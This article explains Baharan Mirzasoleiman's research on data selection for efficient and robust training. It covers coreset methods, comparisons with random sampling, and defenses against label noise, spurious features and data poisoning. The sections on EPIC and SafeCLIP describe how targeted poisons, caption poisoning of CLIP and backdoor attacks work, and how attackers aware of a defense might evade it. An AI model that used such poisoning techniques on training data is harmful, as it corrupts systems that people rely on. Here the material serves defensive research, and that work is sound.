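# Baharan Mirzasoleiman's view that data curation is central to reliable and safe machine learning

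## What Mirzasoleiman claims about training data

Machine learning models learn from examples, and for years developers improved them mainly by training larger models on more examples. Data curation means choosing which examples a model learns from and how much weight each one gets. Baharan Mirzasoleiman is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she leads the BigML research group and, according to UCLA DataX, co-directs a center for AI technology. She joined UCLA in 2020, after a doctorate at ETH Zurich and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford.

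Her central claim is that a model can learn as well from a carefully chosen part of a large dataset as from all of it, and often better. Few would dispute that training on a smaller dataset takes less computation. Her bolder claim is that the right subset also makes the model more accurate and more robust, meaning that its performance holds up when some of the data are wrong, lopsided or malicious. Mirzasoleiman (2022) titled an invited talk *Less Data Can Be More!* and repeated the slogan near the end of a tutorial two years later.

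### What an example does to a model

Suppose a program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. A training example is one photograph with its label, "waterbird" or "landbird". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces a probability for each label when given a photograph. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label in the dataset. Under the usual logarithmic loss, if a photograph is labeled "waterbird" and the model gives that label a probability of 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gives it 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3.

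Training means lowering the total loss. Mirzasoleiman and Joshi, in *Foundations of Data-efficient Learning*, their 2024 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), write that total as

f(w) = Σ fᵢ(w) + r(w),

where w stands for the parameters, fᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, and r(w) is an extra term that typically discourages extreme parameter values. The gradient of an example, ∇fᵢ(w), records how steeply its loss rises as each parameter changes. Training takes a small step the opposite way, from w to w − α∇fᵢ(w), with α setting the size of the step. Each example therefore pushes the parameters in some direction and with some force.

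Bad data also affect what a model learns. Label noise consists of accidentally wrong labels, as when a hurried worker tags a duck as a landbird. If the model already gives that photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a waterbird, the wrong label pushes its score nine times as hard as the right label would have, in the opposite direction. Wrong labels therefore have the strongest effect on a model that has begun to get things right. Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit even random labels, so with enough training they can memorize the mistake.

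In the data poisoning attacks that most concern the BigML group, an attacker deliberately alters a few training photographs by amounts too small to see and leaves labels that look correct. The trained model then behaves normally, except that it misclassifies a particular picture the attacker has chosen.

Spurious features can arise without anyone making a mistake or acting maliciously. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so a model can do well in training by detecting water. According to the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), such correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world conditions shift. The examples of a class that lack its usual spurious feature form a minority group. A duck on a lawn is one such example, and a model that relies on water will probably misclassify it.

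### How the claim has changed

Mirzasoleiman has made much the same case since at least 2021, when she presented *Data-efficient and Robust Learning from Massive Datasets* at an ICML workshop on subset selection. In her abstract, she names two limitations of training on massive data: the cost of hardware and energy, and the "highly imbalanced classes and noisy labels" found in fields such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and fraud detection. Classes are imbalanced when some labels are far rarer than others. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model can reach 99.9 percent accuracy by never reporting fraud. Training on all the data in such cases, she wrote, "does not result in a high-quality model". She argued that training on representative subsets would lower the cost and improve accuracy and robustness against noisy labels.

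By March 2023, she had added "malicious data points" to her list of faults, alongside imbalanced classes and noisy labels. The longer list appears in the abstract of *Coresets for Efficient and Robust Learning from Massive Datasets* (2023), a seminar for the University of Texas at Austin. (A coreset is a small, usually weighted subset that can stand in for the full data in training.) She claimed "strong guarantees", meaning mathematical ones, for the quality of the model and its robustness against noisy labels. She also claimed that a good subset improves robustness against poisoning, but mentioned no guarantee for that.

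Two years later, in a seminar at the University of Illinois titled *Data-efficient Training of Foundation Machine Learning Models*, Mirzasoleiman (2025) applied the claim to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Her examples were language models and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. She worded the claim more mildly than before, writing that training on all the data "does not result in optimal performance" rather than that it fails to give a high-quality model. The abstract no longer mentions malicious data points. She still listed robustness among the benefits, but the methods she promised to present are meant to improve performance and efficiency.

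The abstract of *Towards Data-efficient Training of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a talk that Mirzasoleiman (2025) also gave at Northwestern University, does not mention robustness. Over these four years, she extended the claim to many more kinds of model but said less about robustness for the largest ones. Her interest in small data has lasted. The program for UCLA DataX's *DataX Center for AI Technology Kickoff Event* (2026) lists her talk on how language models learn to reason, subtitled "From Big to Small Data".

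### Five problems and one question

Mirzasoleiman states the view most fully in her 2024 tutorial with Siddharth Joshi, also of UCLA. They open it with five problems that come with very large datasets.

The first is expense. They cite training costs of $78 million and $191 million and a forecast that a $10 billion model might arrive by 2025. They also cite carbon emissions. In a notice about a research grant to Mirzasoleiman, UCLA puts one training run of the language model GPT-3 at about 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and 502 metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what 112 gasoline cars emit in a year. Expense alone would justify the research program, since a subset that only matched the full dataset's performance would still cost less to train on.

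They next argue that smaller, better datasets can produce better models. In one comparison, filtering out bad image-caption pairs raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.62 with 12.8 billion pairs to 0.66 with about 1.5 billion. In another, a carefully selected half of a three-million-pair dataset matched the accuracy of the whole, 0.27, but did not improve on it. Selection did improve the model in a later example from the tutorial, where half of a set of clinical texts trained a better summarizer than the full set did.

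Mirzasoleiman and Joshi explain such results by diminishing returns. They argue that as a dataset grows, each new example repeats more of what earlier ones contained, and a model can learn the non-redundant part better from a subset. The growing redundancy is plausible and explains how a subset can match the full dataset, but it does not by itself explain how a subset can outperform it. That requires something else, such as the discarded examples being harmful or a fixed training budget allowing more passes over the useful ones.

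The remaining three problems Mirzasoleiman and Joshi describe are faults in the data. First, real datasets are biased. In their example, self-driving data divide into shares of 80, 14, 5 and 1 percent. A model performs poorly on the small shares, which they consider a problem for both fairness and safety, and spurious features hurt its performance further when conditions change. Second, real data mostly arrive without labels, so developers use crowds of workers or automatic tools to label them, and large models memorize the resulting errors. Third, examples may be corrupt, because many datasets come from the internet or from users, and visual inspection can miss an attacker's changes.

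Mirzasoleiman and Joshi then ask whether smaller subsets of large data can improve efficiency, performance and robustness together. On the same slide, they limit the tutorial to efficiency and performance, the first two of the five problems. Almost all of the remaining material, which covers image classifiers, models that learn without labels, CLIP and language models, stays within that limit. The tutorial is therefore good evidence of what Mirzasoleiman believes about all five problems, but she and Joshi argue in detail about only two.

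### Filtering and selection

Much of that argument depends on the distinction between data filtering and data selection. Data filtering removes examples with clear faults, such as noise, duplication or irrelevant text. According to the tutorial, it catches only obvious issues and cannot eliminate redundancy. Data selection is the search for the smallest subset from which a model generalizes as well as it would from the full data, or for an order of training examples that gets it to that performance faster.

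Training examples can be redundant without being duplicates. Two sharp, correctly labeled photographs of different mallards on different ponds would both pass any filter, yet the second may teach the model almost nothing after the first. Detecting this redundancy requires comparing examples with each other, or comparing their effects on the model, rather than checking each example on its own. "Data curation" covers filtering, selection, reweighting and rebalancing. Mirzasoleiman prefers the word "selection."

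She also wants selection methods to come with proofs. The abstract of the ICML tutorial *Foundations of Data-efficient Machine Learning* describes the field as "filled with many heuristics that seem contradictory at times". In the tutorial, she and Joshi ask for guarantees on the quality of the trained model and on whether training on the subset converges.

### The slide on robustness

One slide, about a third of the way through, covers robustness, following a remark that a similar framework can deal with noisy labels and poisoning. It cites three of the group's papers, on noisy labels (NeurIPS 2020), poisoning (ICML 2022) and the poisoning of CLIP (ICML 2024). It also briefly states three ideas, all of which start by grouping examples with similar gradients.

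One idea is that the examples at the centers of these clusters are not noisy. Hundreds of correctly labeled ducks push the model in roughly the same direction, while a mislabeled duck pushes it the other way and ends up far from the center, so an example near the center is probably labeled correctly. Another idea is that poisons are "gradient clusters of size 1". A poisoned photograph has to push the model somewhere that ordinary photographs do not, which isolates it and lets a defender find and remove it. The last idea is to balance the clusters early in training. Ducks on water form a large cluster, and without some correction the model may learn to identify waterbirds from them before the few ducks on grass have had much influence.

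Each idea is plausible alone, but it is less clear that they fit together. A rule that drops isolated examples to stop poisoning might also drop rare but legitimate ones, including the 1 percent of driving scenes that the model already handles worst. Several popular selection methods have a similar problem. They keep the examples that are hard for a model, which will include some that are mislabeled. Mirzasoleiman and Joshi point out that mislabeled examples look hard too, because the model more often misclassifies them after getting them right, and its predictions are further from their labels.

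Choosing a good subset is not yet a single solution to all five problems, because what counts as good depends on which problem one is most concerned about. The group has developed different tools for different problems. The UCLA dissertation *Data-efficient and Robust Deep Learning from Large Vision and Language Data* addresses training cost, poisoning and spurious correlations under a single data-centric approach, but that approach combines selecting examples, changing the order of training and reweighting examples.

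### What "safe" and "reliable" mean here

In Mirzasoleiman's work, "reliable" and "safe" have fairly narrow meanings. A reliable model behaves dependably even though its training data were flawed, and safety is the benefit of that reliability when an error could injure someone. The BigML group's examples of safety-critical systems are aircraft, autonomous cars and medical devices. A car's vision system, for example, may have to recognize a pedestrian in a setting that rarely appeared in its training data. This sense of safety does not cover whether a model might pursue its own goals or help a user do harm, though some of the group's recent papers on language models do study the refusal of harmful requests.

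On her home page, Mirzasoleiman describes her main work as improving the quality of big data and adds that she is "also interested in improving the models and learning algorithms". According to a news item there, Yihao Xue, a frequent co-author, received an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant in April 2024, from a fund for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The home page, the tutorial and these talk abstracts contain no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate AI.

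## How a small subset can stand in for a large dataset

The argument for data curation starts from the premise of diminishing returns, which Mirzasoleiman and Joshi tie to a mathematical property called submodularity. Let F(A) be a score for how well a subset A covers the data. F is submodular if adding an example x to a small subset A helps at least as much as adding it to any larger subset B that contains A:

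F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

A photograph of a mallard adds more to a set of five photographs than to the same five plus a thousand others. Submodularity does not determine how quickly the returns diminish. If every photograph in a dataset were unlike every other, the inequality would still hold, but no small subset could represent the whole. Whether a tenth of the data is enough therefore depends on the dataset and has to be tested by experiment.

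### CRAIG: matching the full gradient

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, turned the premise into an algorithm called CRAIG, which they presented at ICML in 2020. If a few weighted examples have gradients that add up to nearly the same total as the full dataset's, training on them should move the parameters in nearly the same way. CRAIG looks for the smallest subset S of the full dataset V, with a weight γⱼ for each chosen example j, such that

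‖ Σ_{i∈V} ∇fᵢ(w) − Σ_{j∈S} γⱼ∇fⱼ(w) ‖ ≤ ε

for every possible setting w of the parameters. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and ε is the error one is willing to accept.

Checking this condition directly would mean computing every gradient at every setting of the parameters, which would cost more than training. CRAIG works with an upper bound instead. Pair each example in the dataset with the chosen example whose gradient is nearest, and let the chosen one stand in for it. Each substitution introduces an error no larger than the distance between the two gradients, so the total error is at most the sum of those distances:

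Σ_{i∈V} min_{j∈S} ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fⱼ(w)‖.

For simple models such as linear and logistic regression, CRAIG can choose the subset once, before training. This is possible because the distance between the gradients of two examples with the same label is at most a constant times the distance between their features, the numbers that describe each example, and features do not change during training.

The subset that makes the sum smallest consists of medoids, the most central examples of the groups they represent. Finding the best medoids is intractable for large datasets, so CRAIG chooses greedily. It starts with an empty subset, adds the example that lowers the sum most, and repeats. Because the reduction in the sum is submodular, the greedy choice of a given number of examples achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible reduction. CRAIG then gives each medoid a weight equal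 to the size of its group, so a medoid that represents 200 ducks changes the parameters 200 times as much as it would with a weight of 1.

The convergence guarantee requires the total loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction by at least some amount μ and so has a single lowest point. If the individual losses are also convex and smooth, and the training steps shrink at a suitable rate, training on the subset ends within 2ε/μ of the full-data solution. Training on the subset takes about as many passes as training on the full dataset, but each pass is shorter.

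The guarantee measures how close a solution is to the one trained on the full data, which may have faults inherited from that data. It can therefore show that a subset does almost as well as the full dataset, but not Mirzasoleiman's stronger claim that a subset can do better.

In experiments with logistic regression on a dataset of 581,012 records, training on a tenth of the data chosen by CRAIG reached a loss similar to that of training on all the data, 2.5 to 4.5 times faster depending on the training algorithm. Training on a random tenth did not reach as low a loss. CRAIG was also tested with a small neural network for recognizing handwritten digits, choosing a new half of the data for every pass. The network trained two to three times faster than with the full data and did better on the test images. This result is encouraging for the bolder claim, but the guarantee does not cover neural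 networks.

### An example with ten gradients

To see how gradient matching treats an unusual example, suppose a model has one parameter and ten training examples. Six have a gradient of 1, three have a gradient of −2, and one has a gradient of 5. The gradients of all ten examples sum to 6 − 6 + 5 = 5.

If CRAIG can keep two examples, it picks a 1 and then a −2. The lone 5 is closer to 1 than to −2, so it joins the cluster of 1s. The weights are 7 and 3, and the weighted sum is 7 − 6 = 1. The error is 4, which is the distance between the 5 and its medoid, 1.

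Whether that error does harm depends on where the 5 comes from. If it comes from a wrong label, the correct total is the nine good examples' sum of 0, and the subset's 1 is much closer to that than the full data's 5. If it comes from a rare but correct example, such as the only duck on a lawn, the subset leaves that example out and its weight goes to one of the common ones.

With a third medoid, CRAIG would also keep the 5, and the weights would be 6, 3 and 1. The weighted sum would then match the full gradient exactly, including the effect of any wrong label. Matching the full gradient is therefore a different aim from resisting bad data, because a close match keeps both the bad examples and the rare good ones that a coarse match may discard.

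### CREST: coresets for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so choosing a subset before training, as CRAIG does, no longer works. In *Towards Sustainable Learning*, Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found that CRAIG "may perform very poorly" on such networks even if it selects a new tenth of the data at the start of every pass. They give three reasons. The gradients change so fast that a subset can stop matching the full data after a few training steps. Networks also learn from mini-batches, small groups of perhaps 128 examples, and the gradients of mini-batches drawn from a weighted coreset can be both noisy and biased. Repeatedly searching the whole dataset also takes too long.

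Their method, CREST, approximates the loss near the current parameters with a quadratic function and periodically compares the quadratic's prediction with the actual loss on a small random sample. It selects new coresets only when the two diverge.

To keep the mini-batches accurate, CREST first draws random subsets, each about 1 percent of an image dataset, and then picks one mini-batch of medoids from each. A random subset's gradient matches the full dataset's on average, and a coreset that closely matches the subset's gradient nearly does too. Searching within small subsets also takes much less computation, and CREST saves more time by dropping examples that the model has already learned.

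This guarantee is weaker than CRAIG's. If the mini-batches' systematic error stays small relative to the full gradient, training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but that point may not be the best solution.

Yang and colleagues tested CREST on three image datasets and on 570,000 pairs of sentences, allowing a tenth of the usual number of training steps. CREST ran 1.7 to 2.5 times faster than full training, with some loss of accuracy. The speedup would have been far greater if selecting the data took no time, so selection seems to have offset much of the gain from training for fewer steps. CREST reduced the relative error, meaning the shortfall from full-data accuracy, by up to 18.2 percentage points compared with other coreset methods, but by at most 2.3 points compared with random mini-batches.

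### CRUST: choosing examples with clean labels

When the data has label noise, the goal is to leave out part of the full gradient instead of copying all of it. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020) proposed CRUST, a method that relies on the structure of the network's Jacobian, in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*. The Jacobian is a table with a row for each training example and a column for each parameter. Each entry records how much the network's output for that example changes when that parameter changes slightly. The table is approximately low-rank if most of it can be reproduced by mixing a few patterns in different proportions.

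Earlier research had found that networks learn quickly along these few dominant patterns and that what they learn there carries over to new data. Learning along the many weak patterns is slow and leads to memorization. Correct labels mostly fit the dominant patterns, and wrong labels mostly fit the weak ones. Because there are so many weak patterns, mislabeled examples scatter in all directions. The tutorial's idea that cluster centers are clean is based on this scattering, and it is why CRUST picks medoids, the most central examples in each cluster.

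CRUST groups the examples by the class the network currently predicts, rather than by their labels, which may be wrong, and picks weighted medoids from each group. It then blends each medoid with a random member of its cluster to reduce the effect of any one wrong label, and trains on the blends. It repeats the selection as the network improves.

Medoids are not always correctly labeled. In the ten-gradient example, the third medoid was the suspect 5. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave wrong labels to half the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Larger coresets had a smaller share of correct labels. Coresets containing 50 percent of the data trained better models than those containing 30 or 70 percent. The best size thus depends on how many labels are wrong, which a developer with real data usually does not know.

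The theorem behind CRUST also requires more than its summary suggests. It applies to a fully connected network with a single output and a smoothly changing Jacobian, trained by gradient descent on squared error. The coreset must closely approximate the full Jacobian, and the fraction of its labels that are wrong must be below δ/8, where δ is the smallest gap between classes when labels are numbers from −1 to 1. That limit is 25 percent for two classes at the ends of the range (δ = 2) and just under 3 percent for ten evenly spaced classes (δ = 2/9). Under these conditions, a network trained for long enough classifies every selected example correctly, including those with wrong labels.

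So the theorem assumes a mostly clean coreset, and the evidence that CRUST finds one is experimental. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues also left a formal proof about performance on new data to future work.

In experiments with 80 percent of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, CRUST reached 58.3 percent accuracy, against 52.3 for INCV, the strongest of eight earlier methods. With 50 percent wrong, CRUST reached 86.3 against INCV's 84.8, but a version that grouped examples by their given labels and did no blending scored only 84.9. At that noise level, selection alone therefore roughly matched INCV, and most of CRUST's lead came from blending and from grouping the examples differently.

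The most realistic test used mini WebVision, which has 66,000 images from Google searches in 50 classes. Its label errors come from the web. In the larger collection it was drawn from, the share of wrong labels ranges from 0.5 percent in some classes to 88 percent in others. CRUST trained on half of the images at a time and reached 72.4 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 percent for INCV.

### When wider models do worse

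Later work from the group suggests that larger models may not cope with noisy labels by themselves. As a network gets wider, its error on new data often falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports that with enough label noise the error then rises once more, so a network of intermediate width does best. This "final ascent" can appear with only 20 percent of labels wrong.

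Two leading algorithms for training on noisy labels, neither of them CRUST, made the final ascent more pronounced. Such algorithms may still help at any given width, but a developer cannot add one to the widest available network and expect the best result. Making the network sparser, with fewer trainable weights, helped.

A larger sample also eased the problem, but curating data by selection makes the sample smaller. Discarding half of the data to remove wrong labels is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of cleaner labels outweighs the harm of having less data.

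### The comparison with random selection

A careful choice of examples has to beat a random one, since random selection takes almost no computation. Guo, Zhao and Bai made an early systematic comparison possible in 2022 with DeepCore, a software library that reimplemented 12 selection methods. The comparison measured accuracy at fixed subset sizes but didn't properly account for the time spent on selection. Liu and Han (2026) also discovered, in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, that a bug in the library dropped CRAIG's weights during training. Results for CRAIG from the original code are therefore not a fair test of the method.

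In *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023) made the random baseline much stronger by drawing a new random subset for every training pass. They compared it with 22 selection methods and eight methods that generate small synthetic datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, repeated random sampling with 10 percent of the data per pass reached 66 percent accuracy, 11 points above the next-best method. This was 3.5 points below training on the full dataset and took about a ninth of the time. Repeated random sampling was also the most robust to noisy labels of the selection methods in their test, which is some evidence against the view that careful selection brings robustness.

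The ten gradients help explain why random sampling does so well. Their total can be estimated by drawing two at random and multiplying the pair's sum by five to make up for the missing eight. A single estimate can be far off, such as 10 for two 1s or −20 for two −2s, but the average over many draws is exactly 5, the true total. CRAIG's two medoids give 1 every time. Over the thousands of steps in training, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not.

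If the random draws don't repeat any example until all have been used, the method amounts to training on the full dataset for fewer passes, with step sizes that shrink faster. The success of repeated sampling is therefore good evidence that long training is wasteful, but much weaker evidence that a model can be trained without most of the examples, because the full run may use them all.

Liu and Han's own benchmark counts selection time. They compared methods under eight time budgets on each of two image datasets, using each method's best combination of subset size and training length. Random sampling or shortened training on the full data won all 16 comparisons. CRAIG won none, even though Liu and Han did not count its selection time. When they separately ranked 11 methods by accuracy at equal subset sizes on Tiny ImageNet, CRAIG came last with one type of network and seventh with another.

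Some selection methods did find better examples than random sampling. Herding, a method from 2009, picks examples whose average stays close to the average of their class. On Tiny ImageNet, a model trained on the tenth of the data that Herding picked was 3.91 points more accurate than one trained on a random tenth, but the whole process took 2.65 times as long. Training on a random 14 percent would have matched that accuracy, and the time spent choosing examples would have been enough to train on a random 30 percent.

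These results are strong evidence against choosing a subset once to save time on a single training run. They are weaker evidence about CREST, which keeps reselecting its subset and was not among the 11 methods. They are not evidence against CRUST, because Liu and Han measured accuracy on standard image sets and did not test resistance to wrong labels. Some winning margins were also small, the narrowest being 0.2 points.

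In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Mirzasoleiman and others in the BigML group worked with researchers at Google to study models that answer questions about images. They found that no earlier selection method consistently beat random choice across subset sizes.

Their alternative, XMAS, first trains a small model on all the data. At seven points during training, it measures how strongly the words of each example attend to parts of the image. Naharas and colleagues prove, for a much simplified one-layer model, that examples with similar attention patterns have similar gradients. XMAS sorts the examples into 1,000 clusters by how these measurements change during training, then takes the same number from each cluster, as far as cluster sizes allow.

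XMAS gives clusters equal shares, whereas CRAIG weights them by size. If the lone 5 among the ten gradients had its own cluster, XMAS would give it a third of the influence instead of a tenth. That would help if the 5 were a rare correct case and hurt if it were a mistake.

XMAS discarded half of LLaVA-665k, a dataset of 665,000 image-and-instruction examples, and a model with seven billion parameters trained on the rest still matched its full-data average across ten benchmarks. On a smaller dataset, Vision-Flan, XMAS could discard 85 percent. Halving LLaVA-665k gave only a 1.2-times speed-up, saving about a sixth of the total time, because training the small model takes time too. Training on a random five-sixths of the data would take about as long, so XMAS has to beat that baseline if the goal is to save time.

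## Poisoned examples and misleading features

Poisoned images and images from minority groups are both rare, and their gradients tend to differ from those of most images with the same label. The BigML group treats them in opposite ways. Its defense against poisoning deletes isolated examples, while its remedy for spurious features trains the model on examples from small groups more often. Both methods do well in the group's own tests, but those tests cover one problem at a time, and a real dataset may have both.

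### EPIC: deleting isolated examples

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a frog. The attacker cannot control the training, but can slightly alter some of the frog pictures in the training data. For the attack to work, the altered frogs have to push the model in the direction that the dog photograph would push it if its label were "frog":

∇L(dog photograph, "frog") ≈ average of ∇L(altered frog, "frog").

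Here L is the loss, and the match must hold throughout training. If it does, a model trained on the frogs also learns to classify that dog as a frog.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) showed that most of the altered images contribute nothing, because most pictures can't produce the gradient the attack needs without a noticeable change. When a network was trained from scratch with 500 poisons, about 8 percent of them were enough for the attack to succeed, and the rest failed without them. The effective share was around 90 percent when the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network, because the attacker then had far fewer gradient values to match.

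During training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of ordinary frogs and toward the target's. They take different paths because each poison began as a different picture. After a few passes through the data, the poisons' gradients resemble neither those of the other frogs nor one another, which is why the tutorial describes poisons as gradient clusters of size 1. When the researchers instead deleted the images with the highest loss or the least confident predictions, they lost more clean data and missed many of the poisons.

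Their defense, EPIC, uses the same kind of clustering as CRAIG. After 10 to 30 normal passes, it picks 10 to 30 percent of the data as medoids, drawn from each class, and deletes any medoid that represents only itself. It repeats this every few passes. In the ten-gradient example, EPIC would delete the lone 5 that CRAIG kept as its third medoid.

On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, an attack called Gradient Matching succeeded 45 percent of the time without a defense and 1 percent of the time with EPIC. EPIC also lowered test accuracy from 94.95 to 90.26 percent, so the protected model made almost twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. With fewer medoids, and so fewer deletions, the attack succeeded 2.3 percent of the time and accuracy was 92.5 percent. When only the last layer was retrained, EPIC cut the success rate of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 86 to 1 percent with no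 loss of accuracy. EPIC was least effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, which makes a model misclassify any picture that carries a chosen pattern. It reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79 to 12 percent.

Yang and colleagues also prove that training with EPIC lowers the loss much as training on all the data does, provided the deletions barely change the total gradient. The theorem covers the model's ordinary performance, but the evidence that EPIC finds the poisons is experimental. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the deletions hurt rare kinds of image more than common ones.

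### SafeCLIP: setting suspicious pairs apart

Attacks on CLIP take effect much faster. CLIP learns by moving its representation of an image closer to that of the image's caption and further from those of other captions. An attacker who pairs one photograph of a cat with captions about planes can make CLIP classify that photograph as a plane. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman note in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) that poisoning one image-caption pair in a million can be enough. When they poisoned one pair in ten thousand, a single pass of normal training made the poisoned pairs indistinguishable from the clean ones. EPIC trains normally for ten or more passes before it first deletes examples, which would be far too late for CLIP.

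Their defense, SafeCLIP, therefore first trains for five passes on images alone and captions alone, so that similar images cluster together and similar captions do too. The poisoned cat photograph joins the other cat photographs, and its false caption joins the captions about planes. One pass of normal CLIP training, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate, then links the large clusters, such as cat photographs and cat captions. The poisoned pair keeps a low similarity score because its image and caption are in clusters that do not match.

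SafeCLIP fits two bell curves to the similarity scores. Pairs with more than a 90 percent probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set, and the rest count as risky. On a dataset of a million pairs, the first safe set held only 11 percent of the data, but 0.000375 percent of its pairs were poisoned, compared with 0.05 percent in the whole dataset. The model then learns to match images with captions using only the safe set. After each pass, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1 percent of the data. In a run of 64 passes, the safe set grew to 80 percent of the data.

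Unlike EPIC, SafeCLIP keeps the suspicious data. It trains on the images and captions of the risky pairs separately, so an unusual but legitimate photograph still improves the model's understanding of images even while its caption is suspect. The separate training also strengthens the defense, since the attack succeeded on 2 of 16 targets without it.

With the full method, the attack succeeded on none of the 16 targets, down from 15 for undefended CLIP. Sixteen targets is a small sample, and a defense that failed 17 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 16 attacks. SafeCLIP stopped every targeted attack on all four datasets in the main experiments, which makes a failure rate that high less likely. It began to fail as the number of poisoned pairs grew. With 0.1 percent of the million pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on one target in 16, and at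 0.5 percent the warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a rival defense, objects that matching captions only for clean pairs harms the model's performance. In SafeCLIP's own results, however, its accuracy without further training averaged 0.9 points above normal CLIP's across ten image-recognition tasks. It was less accurate than normal CLIP on some of them, including food (11.1 percent, compared with 13.0) and ImageNet (18.2 percent, compared with 19.4).

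### Attackers who know the defense

EPIC depends on poisons being isolated, and SafeCLIP depends on their captions matching the images poorly, so an attacker who knows this can try to make poisons without these traits. To get past EPIC, the poisons would need similar gradients throughout training, so that they formed their own cluster. Yang and colleagues argue that making such poisons would be prohibitively difficult and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this, and they left the possibility of choosing better starting pictures to future work. Two years later, *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) still called EPIC the state of the art for detecting poisons with correct-looking labels.

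The group tested SafeCLIP against an attack that gave backdoored images correct captions to exploit the stage that trains on images alone. About 94.5 percent of these images landed in the risky set, and the attack never succeeded. This is encouraging, though the group that designed the defense also chose the attack.

Later research gives little reason to expect such defenses to hold against a determined attacker. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call filtering an "arms race" because attackers can optimize their poisons against whatever sign a filter relies on. Their own filter relies on a property that is harder to hide. A few poisons can change a large model only if they reinforce one another, which tends to leave repeated phrases or odd pairings across the dataset. TraceGuard therefore searches for examples that share a pattern, rather than for isolated examples as EPIC does.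 Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisons and 5.4 percent of the clean examples. It still missed poisons when the attacker knew how it worked, and it removed clean examples from datasets that contained no poison. A minority group may consist of rare examples, and Li and colleagues warn that harmless rare examples can get extreme scores on the measures they use.

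### SPARE: showing small groups more often

Waterbirds, a standard test for spurious features, has the same task as the running example. Its training images include 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land, according to *Discover and Cure* (2023). A normally trained model gets 97.3 percent of images right on average, but 62.6 percent in its worst group. Researchers report this worst-group accuracy separately because failures in a group that makes up 1 percent of the data barely affect the average.

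Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, trace the failure to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to learn simpler features first and lean on them. In their theory, each picture is the sum of a core feature (the bird), a spurious feature (the background) and noise. A network behaves almost like a linear formula early in training, and the influence of each feature on its output grows steadily:

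- the bird's influence grows in proportion to ‖v_bird‖² × (pictures in the class);
- the background's influence grows in proportion to ‖v_background‖² × (pictures in the class with that background − pictures in the other class with it).

The squared lengths measure how strong each feature is. Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 950 of each on their usual background, and the background's squared length is four times the bird's. The bird then contributes 1,000 units to the score and the background contributes 4 × (950 − 50) = 3,600. A duck on water scores 4,600 toward "waterbird", while a duck on a lawn scores 1,000 − 3,600 = −2,600 and is classified as a landbird. The model's outputs therefore separate ducks on water from ducks on lawns after very little training.

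This works only if the common group is much larger than the rare one and the spurious feature is strong. The proof also assumes a two-layer network trained on squared error, with a wide hidden layer and many examples relative to the size of the input. If the background also has less noise relative to its strength than the bird does, the network soon classifies the common group almost entirely by background.

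The group's method, SPARE, trains a model for one or two passes and clusters the pictures in each class by the model's output. It then samples training pictures, giving those in smaller clusters a higher probability of being drawn. In the basic version, every cluster in a class gets an equal share of the sample. SPARE adjusts how strongly it favors smaller clusters according to how clearly the clusters separate.

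| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, normal training | With SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 76.9% |

These gains are large, though average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on the last three datasets. UrbanCars is the hardest of the four for earlier methods because it has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. Methods that corrected for one tended to make the model rely more on the other, and the best of them that didn't use group labels reached 55.8 percent.

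SPARE can also reveal a spurious feature that nobody has identified beforehand. When the researchers inspected SPARE's clusters on a subset of ImageNet, they found that the model associated green leaves with insects. Training on the rebalanced data raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 percent.

### Harder tests from the same group

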